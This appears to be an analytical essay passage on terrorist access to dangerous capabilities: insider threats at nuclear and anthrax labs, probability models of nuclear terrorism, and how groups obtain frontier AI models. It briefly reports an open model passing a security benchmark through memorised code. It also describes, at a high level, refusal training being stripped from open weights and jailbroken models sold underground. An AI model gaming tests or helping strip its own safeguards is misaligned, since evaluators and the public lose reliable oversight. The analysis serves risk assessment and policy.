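Some extremists have already had the access these groups wanted. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, and police in Yemen arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. Ilyass Bougalab had clearance for the most sensitive areas of the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium before he left to fight in Syria. Neither is known to have used his access for an attack. Crenshaw remarks that such people apparently did not realize their inside knowledge could help their cause. That is partly luck, and a group that learned of such a member in time would not have had to recruit an insider.

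### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. In February 2010 the U.S. Department of Justice concluded, in *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*, that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI had earlier concentrated on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later exonerated.

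The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the laboratory work behind the case. In its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), the council's committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which research laboratories had shared with one another, and that the genetic results were consistent with the FBI's view that the spores descended from a flask at Ivins's laboratory. But it found the link "not as conclusive as stated", because similar mutations might have arisen independently and the investigators had not explored this rigorously. The committee also called for more review of inconsistent traces of the strain at an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme.

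The committee did not examine the rest of the criminal case and offered no view on anyone's guilt. Officials replied in the U.S. Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches* that their conclusion had always rested on the whole investigation, which included more than 10,000 interviews. The committee's chair, Alice Gast, told the Associated Press (2011) that the science was consistent with the FBI's conclusions but less definitive than the FBI had said. Ivins was therefore probably the culprit, though the evidence against him was never tested at a trial. It is a little more certain that the sender was some laboratory insider, because laboratories kept the strain.

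If the FBI is right, the insider acted alone and so ran none of the risks of recruiting. His job had given him the access and practice that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked, though the committee found no scientific basis for judging how much skill the letters required.

Insiders with the skill and access to do harm usually don't want to. Bunn and Sagan think that even Ivins probably did not intend to kill, and that he wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat and in his own work. They argue that the death toll would otherwise have been much larger. This is a guess, since Ivins is dead and never confessed, but it fits Karnofsky's argument that the people with the skill and the people with the motive hardly overlap. Little else stops skilled people who have authorised access to a laboratory, so a great deal depends on whether their employer notices when one of them changes.

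### Ignored warnings and misplaced trust

Employers often miss warning signs or fail to act on them. A court-ordered panel of psychiatrists and other experts found that signs of Ivins's mental illness should have kept him from working with anthrax, according to CBS News' *Panel*. He had left his psychiatric history off his annual medical forms. He did give background investigators some clues and signed waivers opening his records, but they did not follow up. Vetting failed whether or not he sent the letters.

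Bunn and Sagan draw ten lessons from past insider cases, many from outside the nuclear industry. One is that managers believe insider threats happen only in other organisations. After the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple in June 1984, officials strengthened Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's protection against attackers from outside. Some suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because she wanted to be seen as secular. Two of them, including her personal favourite, shot her that October. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security staff for political reasons. But her reason was serious, because the proposal would have treated every Sikh guard as a suspect on the basis of his religion.

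Managers also put too much trust in guards. In one database of thefts by insiders at guarded non-nuclear sites, guards committed 41 percent.

People may not report even obvious warning signs when reporting them is difficult. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombing to colleagues and superiors for years before he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Removing an officer took a lot of time and paperwork, the army wanted to keep psychiatrists, and his colleagues knew he would soon move to another base. Every formal evaluation of him was positive. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew of his emails to a suspected terrorist, but each believed the other was monitoring the emails.

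Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which 97 percent of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had already worried supervisors or colleagues. That figure leaves out employees who worry their colleagues but never do any harm. If 200 people at a laboratory worry their colleagues over ten years and one of them turns out to be dangerous, the other 199 were false alarms. Institutions therefore need a response that is mild enough to use often. The IAEA suggests reducing an employee's access until someone has reassessed him, and offering help with money or health problems.

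### How institutions respond

Vetting is meant to reduce the number of employees who would help a group or act on their own. Employers check identity, work history and trustworthiness before hiring, and the IAEA advises them to recheck trustworthiness periodically because people's circumstances and beliefs change. Smirnov, for example, gave no sign of trouble when he was hired.

Employers can also divide access, authority and knowledge so that no one person has enough of all three to complete a crime. The two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to be present for a sensitive task, works on the same principle. An outside group then needs two helpers instead of one. The rule matters even more against an insider acting alone, who now has to find an accomplice and takes the same risk of exposure as an outside group recruiting an insider.

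Insiders sometimes conspire. In 1998 Russia's security service stopped a group of insiders at a large nuclear weapons facility who were trying to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold such material, none of the respondents rated a conspiracy of insiders as a highly credible threat. Bunn and Sagan advise designing security to withstand a small group of insiders.

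The more likely employees are to report an approach, the more dangerous it is for the recruiter. In the invented example above, if the number who would report rises from two in ten to four in ten, the group's chance of finding one helper falls from one in three to one in five, and its chance of finding two falls from one in nine to one in 25. The IAEA also wants staff to report threats against themselves or their families, which vetting cannot prevent.

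Hegghammer recommends that governments run sting operations, partly so that a group contacted by a genuine insider will suspect a trap and turn him away. This would be most useful in cases like Koeberg, where the insider approached the group first.

Some insiders act out of a grievance at work rather than for a cause. In August 2014 somebody inside Doel-4 drained the lubricant from its turbine, which overheated and was destroyed. The damage reportedly cost more than $140 million. Investigators have never identified the culprit but reportedly suspect a labour dispute. The Belgian regulator responded with more cameras, stricter access controls and a rule that two or three people must be present in certain areas. Bunn and Sagan also recommend dealing with grievances early, which is cheaper. Their methods are complaint procedures that lead to action, recognition for good work and curbs on bullying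 managers. In the computer sabotage study, 92 percent of the attacks followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute with the employer.

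## How the barriers combine: two ways of estimating the odds

A group that finds a willing insider still has to do everything else its plan requires. Its chance of success depends on how the chances at each obstacle combine, and two scholars of nuclear terrorism combined them very differently. The political scientist John Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, concluded that the likelihood of a terrorist group coming up with a nuclear bomb is "vanishingly small". Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, worked through an example in which the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack somewhere in the world is 29 percent over a decade.

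### Twenty barriers in a row

Mueller listed twenty barriers between a terrorist group and the use of a crude bomb made from stolen material. A few concern the material or technical skill, but most concern people. Helpers have to stay loyal, nobody can leak the plan, and neighbours and police must notice nothing. Failure at any barrier ends the plan, so the group's overall chance of success is the product of its chances of passing each one, as in Dul's product of necessary conditions.

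He gave the group an even chance at each barrier, although he thought the true odds were much worse at almost all of them. The chance of passing all twenty is then

0.5²⁰ = 1 / 1,048,576,

or about one in a million. With a one-in-three chance at each barrier, which he considered somewhat more realistic, it is about one in 3.5 billion. The odds fall quickly even on a shorter list, since seven barriers at even odds leave less than one chance in a hundred.

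Even if a hundred groups tried, each with even odds at every barrier, the chance that any of them succeeded would be only about one in 10,000. Mueller thought a dozen attempts was more realistic. He also expected each failure to reveal a weakness that defenders could fix, which would make the next attempt harder.

Mueller thinks that groups would make a similar calculation before starting and be discouraged. Unlike a lottery player, who risks only the price of a ticket, a group that failed could lose all its money and its members' lives. Michael Levi, who wrote a book on nuclear terrorism, made the same point with less pessimistic numbers. A group with an 80 percent chance of getting past each of ten barriers has about an 11 percent chance of getting past them all, and Levi thought a group might not consider even those odds worth a serious try.

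### Four routes and repeated attempts

Bunn started with the number of groups that want a nuclear weapon and are capable enough to have some chance of getting one. He put this at two and gave each a 30 percent chance of making a serious attempt in any year, which comes to 0.6 attempts a year. An attempt follows one of four routes to a weapon or the material for one:

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance that it works | Share × chance |
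|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Gift or sale by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The last column adds up to 0.20, so one attempt in five obtains what it is after. The group then has a 40 percent chance of ending up with a working bomb and a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance that a single attempt leads to an attack is therefore

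0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056.

With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly chance of an attack is 1 − 0.944⁰·⁶, or about 3.4 percent. The chance of at least one attack in ten years is 1 − 0.966¹⁰, or about 29 percent.

Bunn presented these numbers as one plausible set and invited readers to substitute their own. He knew of three to six attempts in fifteen years, which works out to a 10 to 20 percent chance of an attempt per group per year if there were two groups. He used 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. If the known attempts were the only ones, his formula gives 11 to 21 percent a decade instead of 29. He also conceded that a 20 percent success rate on the black market might seem too high, because so many sellers have tried to pass off worthless items as bomb material.

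Senator Richard Lugar polled about 85 experts in 2004 and 2005 on the chance of a nuclear explosion within ten years, and their average answer was also 29 percent. Bunn calls the match a coincidence. The match adds little support because the experts were relying on the same sparse record.

### Why the answers differ

A single attempt is almost 60,000 times as likely to succeed on Bunn's numbers as it is with Mueller's even odds at each barrier. The disagreement at each barrier is much smaller, because an 87 percent chance at each of twenty barriers would give roughly Bunn's figure.

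The two estimates differ partly because Mueller counts more steps. Bunn's plan has three stages, which are getting the material, making it work and delivering the result. Mueller divides a similar process into twenty steps, and he notes that some of them combine several tasks and that he could have listed more. If he had split five steps in two and kept even odds throughout, his estimate would have fallen by a factor of 32, though the task would have been no harder. Smaller steps should be given better odds, but people who estimate steps one at a time are often reluctant to go as high as 95 percent.

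Multiplying the same odds twenty times also assumes that a group that passes one barrier is no more likely than any other to pass the next. Suppose one group in ten is very capable and has a 95 percent chance of passing each barrier, while the rest have a 45 percent chance. The average across all groups is still 50 percent at each barrier. But the capable groups have a 36 percent chance of passing all twenty, so a group picked at random has about a 3.6 percent chance, or one in 28.

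Mueller argues that his barriers are effectively independent. For example, finding poorly guarded material has little bearing on whether the group can get enough of it out. He accepts a few links, such as a group gaining secrecy but losing competence when it picks loyal members over skilled ones. He adds that even if such links made success a thousand times more likely, the odds would only improve from one in 3.5 billion to one in 3.5 million. In the example with the capable tenth, the odds improve nearly 40,000 times, so his allowance may be much too small. His better defence is that no existing group is that good at everything. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists but still failed badly at several things it needed to do.

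Having several plans raises a group's chance of success only slightly if each plan faces as many barriers as Mueller lists. Four separate plans, each with one chance in a million, have a combined chance of about four in a million. Having a second way past each barrier within one plan helps far more. If that second way were independent and also had even odds, the group's chance at each barrier would rise from 50 to 75 percent, and its chance of passing all twenty would be about one in 315.

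Repeating a whole plan matters only if the plan has a reasonable chance of working. With Bunn's 5.6 percent chance per attempt, six attempts in a decade have a 29 percent chance of producing at least one success. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, six attempts raise it to only six in a million. Mueller also cites a calculation by the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins, in which a group with even odds of passing each of three barriers has a 12.5 percent chance of success. Those odds might well discourage a group that is staking everything, but they are alarming for everyone else, because six such attempts would produce at least one success 55 percent of the time.

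The remaining difference concerns which groups make an attempt at all. Graham Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, objects that a group would have to pass some of Mueller's barriers before it tried to get the material, so by then its chance of passing them is 100 percent. He thinks other barriers are unnecessary, such as having a skilled team waiting in the target country. If a group had already passed six barriers and two others were unnecessary, twelve would remain, and even odds at each would give it about one chance in 4,000.

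The unnecessary barriers should come off the list, but the ones that a group has already passed still matter because they reduce the number of groups that get far enough to make an attempt. Bunn counts only groups with some real chance of success, and he argues that there were probably none before the late 1980s. His low number of groups therefore includes some of the difficulty that Mueller puts in his chain. Both men also expect groups to make fewer attempts when they think they will fail.

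### Trial and error, and its price

Mueller's calculation assumes the group gets one try at each barrier. Groups can often try again, as Aum did for years. The table below shows how the odds of completing an abstract twenty-step plan change when a group can repeat the steps it fails, and when each try may expose it. Each try has a 50% chance of success unless the table gives another figure.

| Conditions | Chance of completing all twenty steps |
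|---|---|
| One try at each step | 1 in 1,050,000 |
| One try, with one step removed | 1 in 520,000 |
| One try, with a 70 percent chance at each step | 1 in 1,250 |
| Three tries at each step | 7 percent |
| Three tries, 5 percent chance of detection on each | 1.4 percent |
| Three tries, 10 percent chance of detection on each | 0.27 percent |
| Unlimited tries, 5 percent chance of detection on each | 13.5 percent |

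If a group can try each of 20 steps up to three times, and each try has an independent 50 percent chance of working, its chance of passing a given step is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Its chance of passing all 20 is 0.875²⁰, or about 7 percent, which is more than 70,000 times its chance with one try per step.

Trying again can also expose the group. A supplier may become suspicious, or someone who refuses to help may call the police. Suppose that every try carries a 5 percent chance of detection, whether or not it works, and that detection ends the plan. Each try then succeeds unnoticed 47.5 percent of the time and fails unnoticed equally often. The chance of getting past a step within three tries is

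0.475 + 0.475² + 0.475³ ≈ 0.81,

and the chance of getting past twenty such steps is about 1.4 percent.

Detection also limits what persistence can achieve. A group that could keep trying forever without risk would eventually succeed. With a 5 percent risk of detection on each try, even unlimited persistence gives it a 13.5 percent chance. This is because a plan like this takes about forty tries on average, and the chance of getting through forty tries undetected is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent.

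Doubling the risk of detection from 5 to 10 percent makes a group with three tries at each step about five times less likely to succeed. Adding nearly eight steps to the plan would have the same effect. Police can also raise the risk of detection without knowing which step a group is stuck on.

In practice, steps differ in how much a failed attempt exposes the group. A failed experiment in a private workshop may attract no attention, while a failed approach to an insider leaves someone who can report it. Groups can therefore learn a skill by trial and error much more safely than they can recruit that way.

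The table also shows that modest help with every step raises the odds more than complete help with one. Removing one step doubles the original odds, while raising the chance of success at every step from 50 to 70 percent multiplies them by 1.4²⁰, which is more than 800. A tool such as AI could therefore raise the odds a good deal if it made many steps slightly easier.

That comparison depends on all the steps being equally hard. Suppose nineteen steps each have a 90 percent chance of success and the last has a chance of one in a thousand. Removing the hard step raises the group's overall chance a thousandfold, to 13.5 percent, while making the other nineteen certain raises it only about sevenfold. The hard step is close to a strict bottleneck, which a calculation that gives every barrier the same odds cannot show.

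### False precision

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, think that no number of this kind means much. They report that experts' estimates of the yearly chance of an attack range from one in three billion to more than one in two. These extremes are Mueller's and Allison's, but Mueller's figure is for one attempt and Allison's is for a decade. If both are converted to yearly figures, using Bunn's 0.6 attempts a year for Mueller's, they still differ by a factor of several hundred million.

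Downes and Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", a term from the risk researcher John Adams for dangers with too little data to support a probability. An insurer can estimate a young driver's risk from past accidents, but there are no recorded terrorist nuclear attacks to work from, and even the separate parts of the calculation rest on a few cases. Bunn based his estimate of how often groups would turn to the black market on Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, both of which failed to get nuclear material there.

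They also object to the use of event trees, diagrams for multiplying probabilities along a sequence of events. Engineers use them to study things like reactors, whose parts fail at fairly steady rates, but terrorists change their plans when defences change. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists turned to other attacks, such as taking hostages, that killed about as many people. The analyst also has to enter the probability that a group will choose each route, which is part of what the model is meant to predict.

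Bunn acknowledged that groups adapt, but his formula doesn't account for it. With his numbers, if governments closed the insider route completely and the groups that would have used it failed, the ten-year risk would fall from 29 to 17 percent. If those groups instead spread themselves over the other three routes in the existing proportions, the risk would fall only to 24 percent.

History offers a weak test of these estimates. No terrorist nuclear attack has taken place in the twenty years since Bunn's article. The chance of that was about 50 percent if his numbers held throughout, while on Mueller's numbers it was almost certain. The absence of an attack is therefore about twice as likely if Mueller is right, which modestly favours his estimate. It is stronger evidence against the physicist Richard Garwin's 2007 estimate of a 20 percent chance every year of a nuclear explosion in an American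 or European city. At that rate, the chance of going even ten years without one was only 11 percent.

### Ranking policies

Governments still have to decide what to spend on. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, quote the researcher Edieal Pinker, who argued that weighing the costs and benefits of a defence is meaningless without some estimate of how likely the attack is. Giving that estimate in words instead of numbers can hide disagreement. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", but the odds they had in mind ranged from 20 to 80 percent, according to Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*.

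Ezell and colleagues accept that experts find it very hard to give the absolute probability of an attack. But experts can more easily judge which of two attacks is likelier, and a ranking may be enough to decide what to do first. To account for attackers adapting, Ezell and colleagues would estimate the odds under present defences and again after each change.

In Bunn's formula, the number of groups, how often they try, and their chances of building and delivering a bomb affect all four routes equally, so errors in those numbers don't change each route's share of the risk. In his example, insider theft accounts for 45 percent of the risk and supply by a state for 5 percent. On those numbers, a policy aimed only at hostile states, which President George W. Bush thought were the most likely source of such weapons for terrorists, could remove at most 5 percent of the risk.

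The ranking depends on the numbers for each route. If attempts to get a weapon from a state worked 50 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, states would become the largest source of risk. Bunn chose the low figure because a government would be handing its most powerful weapon to people it could not control, and would face overwhelming retaliation if investigators traced the weapon back. Someone who disagrees can dispute that reasoning directly, which is easier than disputing a total of 29 percent.

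Bunn also used the formula to compare two policies. He assumed that better security at nuclear sites would halve the success rate of theft, make black-market purchases 40 percent less likely to work and reduce attempts by a fifth, which would lower the ten-year risk to 14 percent. He assumed that a counterterrorism campaign would eliminate a fifth of the groups and cut the success rate of the rest by 40 percent. His formula then gives a risk of about 15 percent, but he reported 9.4 percent because he applied the 40 percent cut to the yearly risk of 3.4 percent instead of the 5.6 percent chance per attempt. The two policies therefore give almost the same risk, and small changes in their assumed effects could change which looks better. He examined the evidence for each number at greater length in his doctoral thesis, Bunn (2007), *Guardians at the Gates of Hell*.

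Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply to Ezell and colleagues that even a correct ranking can lead to the wrong defence. In their example, an attacker chooses between plan A, with a 30 percent chance of working, and plan B, with a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can either cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or cut the deaths from both to 200,000. Plan B ranks higher, so the obvious choice is to defend against B.

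But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the budget saves 576,000. If the attacker can learn very little in advance, concentrating on B is still better. Brown and Cox recommend defences that hold up reasonably well whatever the attacker may have learned. They add that asking intelligence analysts to allow for the attacker's knowledge can be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things that the analysts don't.

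Some policies look good on almost any of these estimates. Mueller, who thinks the danger is tiny, still favours securing stocks of nuclear material around the world, because terrorists can't make the material themselves and the work is fairly cheap. Bunn, who thinks the danger is large, makes this one of his two main recommendations. They disagree much more about how urgent the work is.

Allison argues that whether the chance of an attack is 1 percent or 20 percent should hardly affect the response, because the consequences would be so terrible. This is reasonable for deciding whether to act at all, but how much to spend depends on the number. Bunn puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so a 1 percent chance over a decade means an expected loss of $40 billion, and a 20 percent chance means $800 billion. With Mueller's even odds of clearing each barrier, six attempts in a decade give an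 expected loss of about $23 million.

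## Access to frontier AI models

A tool that makes every step of a plan slightly easier can greatly raise a group's odds of success, but the group has to get it first. The group can sign up for a public service, get access as an organisation the developer has vetted, or download an open-weight model. The developer's options for dealing with misuse depend mostly on which route the group uses.

When a developer offers a model as a public service, every request passes through the developer's computers. The developer can train the model to decline harmful requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that flag or block them. It can also check who opens an account, look for suspicious use, ban people, fix weak safeguards and, if necessary, withdraw the model. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that it had disrupted a cyber-espionage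 campaign whose operators were using its service.

Anthropic expects this kind of detection to become harder. For now, its highest-risk users stand out by the techniques they ask about. As more attackers ask about the same techniques, the company thinks the best clue will be the software attackers build around a model to link the stages of an attack. A developer probably sees less of that software than of the requests.

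A group can get past account checks by using an account that somebody else opened. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell models with their safeguards already broken, along with AI-powered hacking services. A reseller of a public AI service hides its customers' names from the developer, but the developer still receives their requests. If the developer closes the reseller's accounts, all these customers lose the model at once, so a group that buys this way has an unreliable supply.

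A developer that releases a model only to vetted partners has the same powers and also knows who each customer is. This lets it relax its safeguards for people who defend computer systems, who need answers that a public service might not give. But it also shuts out honest people it has not vetted.

Developers have very little control over a model after releasing its weights. Monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026). Refusal training still works after release, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, its researchers weakened the model's refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns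 put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

| | Decline requests | Watch use and ban users | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Yes | Yes, though resellers hide some users | Yes |
| Vetted partners | Yes, often with looser rules | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights | Only by training, which users can undo | No | No |

A developer can't recall published weights, because anyone who still has a single copy can easily make more. Cronin's point that an open technology is very hard to close again therefore applies even more strongly to weights than to rifles, which a government can collect and destroy.

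Open weights also have benefits. AISI mentions that organisations can run such models privately, adapt them, and rely on them not to change or disappear, and that some safety research needs the weights. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a critic's reply that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. It adds that the White House's voluntary framework, which reviews some closed models for cyber risk, reportedly doesn't so far cover open ones, whose release nobody can reverse.

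### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The US National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had the model by late April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company later invited about 150 more organisations.

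Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to security researchers because, it said, AI models had become better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, describes the purpose as giving the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill with code, which suggests that any company that builds a model sufficiently good at programming will end up with one that has similar hacking ability.

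Some people doubted the motive. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the announcement with OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, a text generator, because it might spread disinformation and spam. The public later eagerly adopted much stronger successors. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

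A company's warning about danger can be correct even if the company has a commercial motive. AISI, which doesn't sell models, found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities. The comparison with GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence that the ability was exaggerated, though it is a fair reason to doubt that a company can keep such an ability to itself for long.

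A few outsiders reportedly got into the model on the day of the announcement, but the preview remained closed to everyone else. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September and reserved Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations. Anthropic describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 declines high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to other Claude models, while Mythos 5.1 answers more of them. A small group can therefore now use the model itself, and safeguards, rather than lack of access, keep it from the most dangerous uses.

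### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open model, the gap is the time between the first day a public closed model matched its score and the day its weights came out.

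Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind the closed models when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open model on 3 December, scoring 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model. The lag had by then grown to 93 days, because it increases by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and then drops. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so open models are probably further behind what exists inside laboratories.

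Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January on its own index of general ability. In October 2025, it had estimated a gap of about three months. The figures cover different periods, and the one-month difference could easily be due to the timing of a few releases.

For misuse, the gap between open and closed models on the relevant skill matters more than the gap in general ability. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and some longer attacks on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. In AISI's tests of models from 2025, the gap was six to ten months. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was level with that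 of a closed model from February.

The successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August, and how far it lags depends a good deal on the test. Anthropic gave it 410 attempts to turn flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. It succeeded 50 times, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. On this test, an open model caught up about four months after the restricted one was announced. But Barry combined many cyber tests for Epoch AI in October and found a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

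Tests can also overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that public questions and answers end up in training data. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a similar problem that the security company Irregular found in GLM-5.3. When the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code, code it had memorised contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that the researchers examined. Irregular had seen this in closed models too, so memorisation doesn't explain the whole gap between public and private tests.

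Open models appear to trail the frontier by three or four months in general ability and about half a year in hacking, with perhaps a longer lag on unfamiliar problems. These are averages for organisations that can run the models. The largest open models need hardware that most people lack, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

### What a delay is worth

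AISI calls the lag "preparation time" because defenders with the best closed models can act before the same ability spreads without safeguards. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw in a widely used program. The maker takes two months to fix it, and most customers take another six to install the update. If an open model that can find the same flaw appears after six months, customers who have not updated are exposed for up to two months. Without the restriction, they would have been exposed for all eight months.

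Publishing the fix can shorten this period. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the updates reached users. In such cases the lag helps only if companies also deliver updates quickly.

Some repairs take much longer than six months. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, US security agencies and a group of large technology firms urged a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption in early December 2026, after recent advances in code-breaking. Replacing encryption means changing a huge number of systems, many of them old. A lead of a few months lets the most careful organisations go first, but the rest will probably still be replacing theirs when the lead runs out.

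A lag also doesn't stop a group that is willing to wait. In April 2026 about fifty organisations had access to Mythos Preview. By the autumn a group without that access could download a model that did nearly as well on at least one test. The barriers around nuclear material have held for decades because a group can't get a bomb by waiting for older designs to become available. A group can often get a capable AI model by waiting, although by then defenders have a better one.

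Either attackers or defenders could gain more from a frontier model, because they need different things from it. A defender has to fix or guard every serious flaw, which takes staff and money as well as a good model, while an attacker needs to find only one that somebody missed. But the defender can search its own code first, and a good fix, once installed, protects against every later model that looks for the same flaw.

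### Removing the skill before release

Before releasing its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and practice environments to make the model less useful to attackers, while keeping its general coding skills. The model scored 81 percent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

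A score of 81 percent means the filtering left most of the hacking ability in place. Much of what remained probably came from general coding skill, which fits Anthropic's explanation for Mythos Preview. A company could remove more only by making the model a worse programmer, and programming is a large part of what its customers want.

Filtering a model's training data leaves less dangerous knowledge for users to recover than training the model to decline requests, because users can undo the refusals. Further training could still restore some of the skill, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Retraining takes data, expertise and computing power, which a state's hackers are more likely to have than a small group.

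Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber ability. This seems to allow an open model to match the best closed one, so the permitted level rises as closed models improve. The policy therefore slows the spread of cyber ability a little but sets no fixed limit on it.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers used automated tools written for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its own systems. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the attackers combined these tools with cheap, capable open models or with access to AI services through illegal resellers. Some victims lost services, and others had intruders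 in their systems.

UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says that AI tools search for systems exposed to the internet and try weak passwords, and that they can find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw faster, cheaper and more persistent attempts, but no new kinds of flaw.

The NCSC's warning is good evidence that attackers use both routes around the developers' safeguards, but weak evidence of how much harm resulted. The NCSC's annual report counted 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, 80 of them nationally significant, but it covers the year to 31 August 2026, which ended just before the rise. Free automated tools for penetration testing also appeared during 2026. If those tools were the main cause of the rise, a slightly weaker model might have worked about as well for the attackers, and keeping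 GLM-5.3 from them would have prevented few of the attacks.

Besides limited access, criminals faced high costs and had little incentive to change methods that already worked, according to Axios, and both of these barriers are falling. AISI estimated that one full run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. At those prices, a group of almost any size can afford many failed attempts.

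### Whether access still limits cyberattacks

A group planning a cyberattack doesn't need to ship supplies, cross a border or hide a workshop. If it already has an AI model and the hardware to run it, it avoids most of the physical shortages that held back Aum Shinrikyo and Guevara. Whether access to a frontier model is still a bottleneck depends mainly on the group's target.

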